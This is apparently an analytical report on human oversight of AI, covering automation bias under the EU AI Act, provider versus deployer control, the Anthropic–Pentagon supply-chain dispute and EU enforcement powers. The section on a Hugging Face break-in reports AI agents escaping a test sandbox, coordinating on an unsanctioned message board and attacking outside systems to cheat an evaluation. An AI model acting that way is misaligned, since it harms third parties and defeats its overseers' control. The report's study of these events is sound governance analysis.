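The calculation also ignores the errors that reviewers introduce. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that a test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. Suppose the 100 errors are among 1,000 claims. If caseworkers correct 36 of the errors but wrongly change 4% of the 900 correct marks, they introduce 36 new errors, and the total is still 100.

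Such mistakes are common in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with cadets at the US military academy at West Point. The rate of automation bias was 9.0% in the public and 3.9% among the cadets. Algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust a machine's advice even when it is better, was far more common, at about 45% in both groups. Warning caseworkers only against trusting the software could therefore make their decisions worse.

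### Who controls the causes of automation bias

The EU AI Act names automation bias, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe it is the first EU law to name any cognitive bias. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to enable the people who oversee it to remain aware of the bias. The deployer must assign oversight to competent people with training, authority and support, but that provision does not mention the bias.

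Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this division does not match the causes of automation bias. Psychologists have linked the bias to the interface's design and how it presents information, which the provider controls. They have also linked it to workload, training, accountability for results, the social environment and tiredness, which depend mostly on the deployer or the individual. In the benefits office, the software company can add a warning to the screen, but it cannot hire a second caseworker or allow more time for each claim. In her analysis of the Act, summarised by Universiteit Leiden (2026), Melanie Fink also counts the overseer's environment as one of three markers of effective oversight, along with authority and comprehension.

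Interpretation could remove part of the mismatch. Laux and Ruschemeier consider it plausible to read the two provisions together, so that deployers must also make overseers aware of the bias to the extent that deployers control its causes. But awareness is a poor goal, because a lighter workload can reduce the bias without making anyone more aware of it, and a provider might think that printing a notice is enough to meet the duty. Laux and Ruschemeier would read the Act as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. They also want the technical standards that will support the Act to refer to the current state of research, so that providers, and ideally deployers, have to keep up with it.

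Because the Act does not mention other biases, providers have a reason to design systems that encourage people to reject too much rather than too little, as Laux and Ruschemeier point out, and the resulting errors harm the deployer and the affected person. One could defend the omission as a choice to protect human autonomy while accepting some human error. That defence is weaker in the benefits office, where a claimant would lose money to protect the caseworker's autonomy.

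Even a well-placed duty would be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad decision rarely proves bias, since an alert caseworker can also misread a payslip. An investigator usually needs many decisions to show bias, and re-enacting them as an experiment would be slow and expensive. Someone also has to know what the right decisions were. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider considers it fair if every group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. If the system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the women's rate is 75% of the men's, so it fails the provider's test. The employer may still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not simply adopt the provider's threshold. If people disagree about the right outcome, it is hard to prove that bias made the overseer miss it.

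For now, Laux and Ruschemeier expect the evidence to come from expert witnesses, who could examine the conditions of the review and look for signs of inattention, such as approvals a few seconds apart. An office could also produce better evidence in advance by slipping 20 old claims with known answers into each caseworker's queue every month, some marked correctly and some incorrectly. It would soon have enough data to see how often each caseworker caught errors and how often she introduced them. This works only for claims with an undisputed answer, but a benefits office has many of those, such as claims with a missing document.

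The office would have to keep testing, because reliance on a machine changes over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky who adjusted their decisions to a risk-scoring tool and later drifted back. A test in the tool's first months would have given a misleading picture of how the judges used it later.

Courts can instead ignore the reviewer's state of mind and examine how much the machine's output determined the result. In the *SCHUFA* credit-scoring case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision can count as automated under data protection law if a lender relies decisively on a score, even where a human formally makes the final decision. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could do everything the AI Act requires about automation bias and still have made an automated decision. This approach avoids psychology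 but still needs evidence, and it is almost impossible for an outsider to prove who or what really made a decision.

### Control without approving every act

If people notice only half of the errors in front of them, asking them to approve every act takes a lot of work for the control it provides. Nor can people approve every act of an AI agent that takes hundreds of steps in a few minutes. One alternative is the human-on-the-loop approach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes another, in which a person "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Both can preserve control if the organisation combines them with sampling, limits on what the system may do and automated checks.

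Suppose an office receives 10,000 claims a month and its caseworkers glance at 9,000 of them. In the same time, they could study a random sample of 200, spending up to 45 times as long on each. If an update causes the software to mishandle 2% of claims, and caseworkers notice the fault in half of the affected claims they study, each sampled claim has a 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that a month's sample reveals it is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Once they find the fault, the office can stop the system, or at least the faulty function.

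Sampling can reveal a fault, but it corrects few of the affected claims. The update would have affected about 200 claims that month, and the sample would contain about four of them, so the office would have to search for the others and reopen them. Sampling also often misses rare errors. A fault that affected one claim in 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of being found in the same month. If such a fault could leave a family without its rent, the office needs a safeguard that works even if nobody notices the fault.

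Limiting an AI system's permissions provides some human control. A system that cannot refuse a claim or stop a payment cannot do so by mistake, however tired the caseworker is. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says that an agent with more access can do more harm if it acts incorrectly or exceeds its instructions. An office that handles claims could let the software approve routine payments up to a fixed sum and require a person to decide every refusal. Caseworkers would then have more time for the decisions that are hardest on claimants.

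Automated checks can examine every case without tiring. According to the same AISI primer, monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or call in a human reviewer. For example, a rule might hold any claim that the software marks as incomplete even though all the required documents are on file. But a check finds only what its designers thought to look for. Xu and colleagues also found that the model's own confidence is a weak guide to where people should look. A checking program that runs on the same model may share its blind spots.

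The law may still require a person to be involved in each case. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says in discussing recruitment tools that meaningful human involvement must extend to every candidate, including those with low scores, and that helping to configure the model is not enough. Under that approach, an employer that reviewed only a sample of rejections could not describe the others as human decisions. It might still control its system well, but it would have to treat those rejections as automated and give the candidates any protection the law provides for automated decisions.

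With fewer individual approvals, the important human decisions become those that set the payment limit, the sample size and the rules for holding a claim. Whoever makes these decisions needs the same five things as the caseworker. If the software company recommends a payment limit and the head of the office approves it without seeing how many wrong payments it would allow, or without being able to lower it later, that approval is also a formality.

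## Providers or their customers: who decides how AI is used

The head of the benefits office can cap the payments the software approves, but only if the software company has built a setting for this. The company in turn depends on what the developer of the underlying model allows. Providers therefore decide much about how an AI system is used before customers make any decisions, and some keep their influence long after the sale.

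### What a provider can decide

The provider of a model decides whether to release it, which customers to accept and what terms they must agree to. After the sale, the provider may be able to replace the model with a new version or withdraw it.

Anthropic restricted two model releases in 2026. In April, citing a leap in hacking ability, it gave its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic briefed senior government officials before anyone outside the company received the model, and later gave government partners access. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws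 but an unclear practical gain in finding them, which partly supports Anthropic's reasoning. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

Then in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models, the most capable kind, until its filters against misuse improve. A benefits office waiting for the next model to fix a known error would have to keep waiting or find another supplier.

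Anthropic also limits what customers do with the models they have, and these limits give it very different degrees of control. It trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, and these refusals work even if nobody at the company knows about the request. In the commercial version, it runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that forbids some applications, but the company has to rely on their promise unless it can see what they do.

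Who can update or withdraw a model depends on where it runs. If it runs on the provider's computers, the provider can move every customer to a new version or end the service. If the customer holds its own copy, the provider can only offer a replacement, and the customer decides whether to install it.

### Wang's two models of final authority

Wang compares the case for giving the provider the last word with the case for giving it to the deployer. The provider knows the model's training, test results and dangerous abilities before anyone else does, while the deployer knows the setting and bears the consequences. Suppose an AI agent is about to send a confidential file to an outside law firm. The provider can train the model to refuse obviously dangerous transfers, but it cannot know whether this firm is an approved recipient or whether the account is somebody's personal one, which the deployer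 can find out.

Wang rates both answers on six criteria:

| Criterion | What it asks | Provider decides | Deployer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consequence alignment | Does whoever decides also bear the consequences? | Weak to moderate | Strong |
| Context sensitivity | Can they distinguish actions that look alike but differ in their setting? | Moderate | Strong |
| Runtime portability | Does the arrangement still work across several suppliers' systems? | Weak | Strong |
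| Evidentiary closure | Does it leave a record of the action, the policy applied and any review? | Moderate | Strong |
| Frontier-risk visibility | Can they see new dangers in a model early? | Strong | Moderate |
| Anti-concentration | Does it avoid adding to the power of a few companies? | Weak | Strong |

The deployer does better on five of the six, but Wang thinks the provider should decide whether to release a dangerous capability or connect it to dangerous tools, because only the provider may be able to see the risk in time. The deployer should decide whether a particular action goes ahead under its own policies. For actions that raise both kinds of risk, Wang recommends "layered dual control", which presumably means that either side can block them.

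Wang works at Ond Holdings Inc., a company in Toronto, and the paper favours an approach called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, in which each action carries a certificate that records its approval. Wang acknowledges being closer to this approach than to its rivals and says this could bias the comparison. Two of the criteria, portability and record-keeping, describe what the approach is designed to provide, though the deployer still wins three to one without them. But the ratings are Wang's own judgements, and counting them treats all the criteria as equally important. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, seeing that danger early would matter more than the other five criteria together.

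Some of Wang's evidence can also be interpreted in more than one way. Two-thirds of the technology chiefs in an IBM survey said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control. Giving them more authority would close that gap, but so would moving some of the liability to providers. Wang also argues against concentrating authority in providers because the average score on an index of developers' transparency fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. Yet when providers disclose less, deployers also know less about the models they are supposed to govern. Wang's main example of the provider's side is an essay in which Amodei calls for frontier models to be tested and audited, with power to block their release. If an outside authority held that power, providers would have less authority than they do now.

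The largest difficulty with Wang's case for the deployer is its assumption that the deployer bears the consequences. That is roughly true of a company that changes its own payment system by mistake. In the benefits office, a wrong refusal leaves the claimant without her rent money, while the office may only have to apologize. If whoever bears the consequences should decide, the claimant would have the final say, which nobody proposes. A public body's authority over claims must instead come from the law that created it and the voters who can replace the people in charge. Wang's case is therefore weaker where the deployer exercises power over others, which was the situation when Anthropic and the US military came into conflict.

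### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. For national security work, Anthropic supplied a version called Claude Gov under a less restrictive usage policy that allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations. The policy always prohibited two uses: mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could identify a target and launch a strike by itself. The Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, did not at first regard these limits as a security risk. According to the District Court for the Northern District of California, the department cleared Anthropic for top-secret work and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

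That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions.

Amodei objected to autonomous warfare on the grounds that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be. He objected to surveillance on the grounds that AI had made possible things that existing law was not written to address. The first objection draws on what a provider knows about its model, and would no longer apply if the model became reliable enough. The second is mainly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid, on which a software company has no special expertise. Amodei also accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another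 supplier.

The Pentagon objected that a supplier should not limit military operations beyond what the law does. Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Michael also reported that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei later confirmed that the company had no objection to that use. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues more generally, without accusing Anthropic of bad intent, that a supplier that can withhold, alter or put conditions on critical technology creates an operational risk even if it never plans sabotage.

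On 24 February 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

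Formal designations under two statutes followed in early March, and the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. But talks had not ended. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed a designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract and wrote that the two sides were "very close".

### The California ruling

Anthropic sued in two courts because Congress sends challenges under one of the statutes directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. The trial court in San Francisco heard the rest. On 27 August 2026, Judge Rita Lin found no material dispute about the facts and ruled for Anthropic on most claims without a trial.

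The statute before Judge Lin, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert such a system. Lin read this as covering covert acts, and held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The Pentagon had also skipped required steps. Its files contained no discussion of less intrusive measures. The regulations required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

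The government lost much of its original case because of a technical finding. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, and cannot see the prompts. The deployed copy is static and can only be replaced with a complete new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before use. The government then relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than other AI models whose workings nobody can inspect.

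Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment's protection of speech by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by denying the company a hearing beforehand. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors to cut all commercial ties with the company.

Anthropic lost one constitutional claim because it had not shown that Trump clearly exceeded presidential power by ordering agencies to stop using its products. Lin treated Hegseth's 27 February order to contractors as a final decision that a court could review, but did not decide whether his instruction the same day to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk was also a final decision. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms, and it does not settle whether the military may use AI for the two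 prohibited purposes. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That case concerns a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Under section 4713 of title 41, the risk can come from "any person" and includes the possibility that the person may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use. This wording is broader than that of the statute before Judge Lin, so the two courts could reach different results without disagreeing on the law.

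They did differ about what the facts showed. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The argument over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin had attributed refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a health agency, to its use of the ordinary commercial version. She had also noted that Anthropic did nothing to stop the military operation.

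Both findings can be true, because a model that its maker cannot reach may still refuse a request as a result of its training. The absence of a remote off switch therefore does not guarantee that the model will work in an emergency. Testing reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since a refusal too rare to appear in tests could still occur in use. The risk is a sound reason for the Pentagon to be careful about any model trained to refuse some requests, but a weaker reason to single out Anthropic, given the government's concession about other models.

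The D.C. Circuit rejected the constitutional claims too. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on regulation. It also found that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the exclusion afterwards, and that the Act lets an agency delay notice when national security is urgently at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the Act's definition of a supply chain risk, according to Clearinghouse's summary of the case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

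The decision does not revive the measures Lin had blocked, which Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) lists as the government-wide ban, the order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic, and the parallel designation. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but do not let it make contractors stop using Claude for everything else. Neither court decided whether the government could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude, because Hegseth did not carry out that threat.

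On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On the legal site Lawfare, Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's own words describe different threats. Morse (2026), also on Lawfare, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are a thin basis for a forecast. The case was still open in late November.

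### Refusing to sell, refusing to buy and directing use

The dispute involves three separate rights, although much of the public argument treated it as a single question of who controls military AI. The two sides disagreed less about some of these rights than their statements suggest.

A right to refuse to sell lets a provider decline a customer or a purpose. Anthropic relied on this right when it offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. The threatened use of the Defense Production Act would have overridden it. A penalty so large that no company could afford to refuse would have a similar but milder effect. Anthropic told the California court that the measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

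A customer with a right to refuse to buy can reject a product or its terms for its own reasons. Nobody in the litigation denied that the Pentagon has this right. Judge Lin said the department was free to choose its AI vendor, and Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer said in the Washington case that the government could simply not buy. The parties disagreed about how far a refusal may extend to other people's purchases. The Pentagon has an obvious interest in what a contractor builds into a weapon, but hardly any in which program that contractor uses to answer letters from its other customers.

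A right to direct use after sale is more intrusive, because it gives the provider a say in the customer's work. How much say depends on how the provider can exercise that right. The two prohibitions on Claude Gov were purely contractual. Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor see a breach, so in practice it could only complain, sue or decline to supply the next model. The requirement to call for an exception in real time, if Michael described it correctly, would have gone further, since an officer in the middle of an operation might have had to wait for a company's answer.

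The same differences matter for the benefits office on a smaller scale. The software company and the city may each refuse to enter a contract. But if the company can change the rules for sorting claims after the contract begins, it shares decisions that the law assigns to the office. The office then needs to know about this power before it signs and have a fallback in case the company uses it.

### Private vetoes and unchecked governments

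The first objection to provider control is the lack of accountability, since voters did not elect Anthropic's managers and cannot remove them. People who support Anthropic's two prohibitions might object to another company's. The benefits software, for example, might come with a term that forbade its use to pay workers on strike. If the law entitled those workers to benefits, the company would be obstructing the legislature's decision, and the office would have to sort their claims by hand or break the contract. Providers' views, owners and terms also change, and a restriction that depends on one chief executive's convictions may end when that executive leaves.

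This objection is strong against a live veto, and against a restriction that a provider adds once a public body depends on the product. It is weaker against a limit that both sides agreed to before the sale. The Pentagon had worked under the two prohibitions for some time, and it could have bought a product without them. A public body that knowingly accepts a limited tool has made a decision about its own work. It loses control only if it cannot find another tool or stop using this one in reasonable time.

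The opposing worry is that a government able to demand every lawful use would face no check outside itself. The law does limit what it can demand, but officials usually interpret the law first, and courts may never hear about a secret programme. The law can also lag behind technology. A rule written when surveillance required thousands of analysts may have implicitly relied on the cost of employing them and the chance that some would object. An AI system that did their work would remove both obstacles without any change to the rule.

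A supplier's refusal is nevertheless a poor check. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns, and if any of them can do the job, the refusal changes only who does it. A refusal could still be useful by bringing the question to the public, as it did here, but only if companies can refuse without ruin. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that part of the case for a rehearing is that American companies would risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, likewise warns of uncertainty for contractors. Anthropic and CCIA both have an interest in suppliers' freedom, but the concern is reasonable even for people who think Anthropic was wrong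 about the two uses.

Both objections are reasons to let the legislature decide what the military may do with AI. A statute on autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance would bind every supplier and every official, and voters could replace the legislators who wrote it. Until such a statute exists, it makes sense to protect the provider's right to refuse to sell and the government's right to refuse to buy, and to be more suspicious of either side's claim to direct the other after the sale. Wang's dual control is less helpful here because it would let either party block an autonomous strike but gives no reason why a company's block should count for as much as a government's.

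### Downloadable models

All of these arguments depend on the provider keeping some control over its model. A provider gives up most of that control if it publishes the model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The table compares this with the two usual ways of supplying a model.

| Can the provider... | Model on the provider's computers | Copy supplied to one customer | Downloadable model |
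|---|---|---|---|
| choose its customers? | Yes | Yes | No |
| see how they use the model? | Usually | Only if the customer lets it | No |
| replace the version in use? | Yes | Only if the customer installs the new one | Only if the user installs the new one |
| stop the use? | Yes | Mainly through the contract | Only through a licence that it can rarely enforce |

The licence for a downloadable model may forbid surveillance or weapons, but a provider that does not know who has the model cannot tell who is breaking the licence. Removing the file from its website does not affect existing copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The provider's last effective decision is therefore whether to release the model, and it has to consider every later use when it decides. Anthropic was able to release Claude Mythos Preview to a few organisations in April, and then give wider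 access to a model of the same class after adding safeguards, only because it had kept the weights.

A deployer gains some advantages when the provider no longer has a say over the model. If the benefits office ran a downloaded model on its own computers, no supplier could replace the tested version overnight, retire it or add a new condition. The office could keep the old version as part of a fallback while it tried a new one. But the office or a contractor would have to take over the provider's work of finding and repairing the model's faults and watching for misuse. A small city might end up depending on that contractor as heavily as it had on the original provider.

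## When public authorities may stop or restrict an AI system

A city that runs its own copy of a model need not worry that a supplier will switch it off, but a public authority may still order the city to stop using it. Under the EU AI Act, national authorities can address such orders to any "operator", which includes deployers as well as providers, importers and distributors, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 79*. The benefits office could therefore receive an order itself, even though an outside company made its software.

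### From approval to prohibition

An authority should need more evidence for a measure that disrupts more people, although imminent harm can justify acting on less evidence. The table applies this principle to six powers.

| Power | Effect | Evidence it calls for | Urgency it calls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | Nobody may use the system until the authority agrees | The provider has to show that the system is acceptable | None, because nobody depends on the system yet |
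| Order to correct | Use continues while the operator repairs a fault | A specific fault or breach | Low |
| Suspension | Use stops while the authority investigates | Reasonable suspicion of serious harm | High, because the harm would come before the findings |
| Withdrawal from the market | New customers cannot get the system | A finding that it is unlawful or dangerous | Moderate |
| Recall | Existing customers lose it too | Strong evidence that continued use is worse than stopping | High, unless customers get time to prepare |
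| Prohibition | Nobody may supply or use a whole kind of system | Evidence that the kind does harm even when it works | None, because a legislature can take its time |

The AI Act has no general system of approval. Blockport's *EU in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic over model access* notes that companies need not submit models for government review before launch, and that the White House was considering such a review for the most powerful models. The Act's prohibitions apply mostly to particular uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibitions, including bans on social scoring and emotion recognition at work. Eight took effect in February 2025. The ninth, on systems that generate sexual images of children or of people who have not consented, takes effect in December 2026.

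Withdrawal and recall affect the benefits office differently. Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal as keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market, so the office could go on using the copy it has. Recall includes disabling a system that deployers already use, so caseworkers might suddenly lose their sorted list.

Whether an authority should suspend a system depends partly on the deployer's fallback, its tested way of keeping the service running without the system. Suppose the office receives 500 claims a day, and an inspector suspects that an update makes the software wrongly refuse 100 of them. A well-practised office would delay 20 claims a day with the system off. If a delay hurts a claimant as much as a wrong refusal, and p is the probability that the inspector is right, suspension does less harm when

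100p > 20

She should therefore suspend the system if she is more than 20% sure that it is faulty. But if caseworkers can sort only 60 claims a day by hand, suspension would delay 440 and do more harm than the fault, even if she were certain the fault existed. An authority may have the legal power to stop a system but be unable to use that power responsibly because the deployer did not maintain its fallback.

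### Article 79, step by step

The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) describes enforcement of the Act as a hybrid. National authorities enforce the rules on AI systems, while the European Commission enforces those on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 79* gives the national procedure for a system that presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights:

1. A market surveillance authority that has "sufficient reason" to suspect such a risk evaluates whether the system complies with the Act. It pays particular attention to vulnerable groups.
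2. If it finds a breach, it orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall the system. It may set the deadline, but the operator gets 15 working days at most.
3. If the breach extends beyond the country, the authority tells the Commission and the other member states.
4. If the operator does too little in that time, the authority must take provisional measures. It can prohibit or restrict the system on the national market, withdraw it or recall it. It then sends the Commission and the other states the details, including the operator's arguments.
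5. If neither the Commission nor another state's authority objects within three months, the measure counts as justified. For prohibited practices, the period is 30 days.

A run of successful appeals against refusals might be enough evidence to start this procedure for the claims software. The operator has a short deadline, but the Article sets no deadline for the evaluation, which could take much longer. The Article also gives authorities no power to suspend a system on suspicion alone, although the EU's general market surveillance regulation lets them act faster against products that present a serious risk.

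Under the European Commission's *Article 83*, an authority that finds a formal fault in a high-risk system, such as missing documentation, must first give the provider time to correct it. If the fault persists, the authority restricts the system or takes it off the market. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 82 Compliant AI Systems Which Present a Risk* covers high-risk systems that meet every requirement but are still dangerous. The authority must require the operator of such a system to remove the risk.

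Under Article 79, an authority can order a system to be corrected only if it finds a breach, and an EU reform called the Digital Omnibus has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028. Until then, an authority examining the benefits office's claims software could check it against the prohibited practices and the transparency rules, but hardly against the requirements for high-risk systems. Even if the authority found that the software was harming families, it might struggle to identify a provision that the software had breached.

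### Article 93 and general-purpose models

If the fault lies in the underlying model, a national order to one city would leave every other customer exposed, but the Commission can act against the model's provider. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists the Commission's powers. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to it, and Article 93 lets it take measures against the model. Article 101 lets it fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million. The Commission can fine a provider for a misleading answer as well as for a breach.

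Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission may "request" three kinds of measure where necessary and appropriate:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of model providers
- measures to reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level
- restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model

A provider that refuses a request may have to pay a fine. Before making a request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue. If the provider of a model with systemic risk then offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.

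The thresholds in Article 93 are oddly placed, because the text requires an evaluation and a substantiated concern before the Commission asks for a safety measure but not before a recall, which does far more damage to customers. In practice, a recall without an evaluation would be hard to defend in court as necessary and appropriate. Article 93 also does not specify how long a restriction may last. The first kind of measure does not cover Article 55, which obliges providers of the riskiest models to assess risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has to enforce those duties through another kind of measure or a fine.

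### The Hugging Face break-in

The Commission could use these powers from 2 August 2026. An incident days earlier shows how much they can fail to catch. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the cybersecurity abilities of AI agents when, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, its models left their secure test environment and entered internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on the test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

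OpenAI had the earliest chances to intervene. Before the test, it chose how to isolate the agents and how closely to watch them. During the test, it could have shut them down if someone had noticed that the supposedly isolated agents were exchanging messages. Hugging Face could defend its own systems once it detected the intrusion, but it had no control over the test.

Public authorities could do very little in July. Reuters reported that OpenAI told the Commission about the incident before the public learned of it, as did Anthropic, whose models had broken into three companies during tests (Foo, 2026). But the Commission could not yet investigate model providers, order corrective measures or impose fines (Soares, 2026).

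A break-in a few months later would have raised a different problem, because the Act might not have covered an internal test. According to the European Commission, the rules for general-purpose models apply to providers that place models on the EU market, and the Act exempts research and testing before that point. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for a planned trial outside the laboratory, which does not fit an accidental escape well. Even if the Act applied, taking a model off the market would not stop its developer from running it in an internal test. To stop the agents themselves, an authority would need power over the developer's experiments and someone inside the company who could carry out its order within minutes.

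California took another route and sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). The allegation concerns choices that OpenAI made before the agents escaped, when precautions would have been easiest to take, and it does not depend on whether OpenAI had placed a model on the European market. If the court accepts it, developers will have a strong reason to treat isolating their tests as a duty to outsiders. But California still has to prove its case. The lawsuit may prevent another incident, but it was filed four months after the break-in, too late to stop this one.

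### The Commission's questions

The Commission began using its new powers in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to Cornelißen, the Commission had not publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents before.

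By mid-October, the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office had found the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily insufficient. In November, the Commission followed up by asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

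These are sensible questions, but they show that months after the incidents, the authority with the power to recall the models did not know how many there had been. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' answers. People familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that formal investigations could open in December or slip to January. They said the incidents might count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, a reading that legal experts had questioned in October.

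### A ban for everyone

The powers in Articles 79 and 93 leave most decisions with providers and deployers until something goes wrong. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a US bill that would restrict AI before anything goes wrong. According to the magazine Reason in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (November 2026), the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The bill has not become law.

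Under such a ban, a developer could not release a superintelligent system, a hospital could not adopt one, and a patient could not choose to rely on one. A regulator could not approve a system even if convinced it was safe. Congress would keep the decision because it could repeal the law. The ban would preserve society's collective control over these systems by taking the choice away from individuals, organizations and regulators.

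That trade-off is easiest to justify for systems that nobody could reliably stop after release, because an order to suspend or recall them might have no effect. The bill also avoids the problem with the Hugging Face test because it would cover development inside a company as well as sales.

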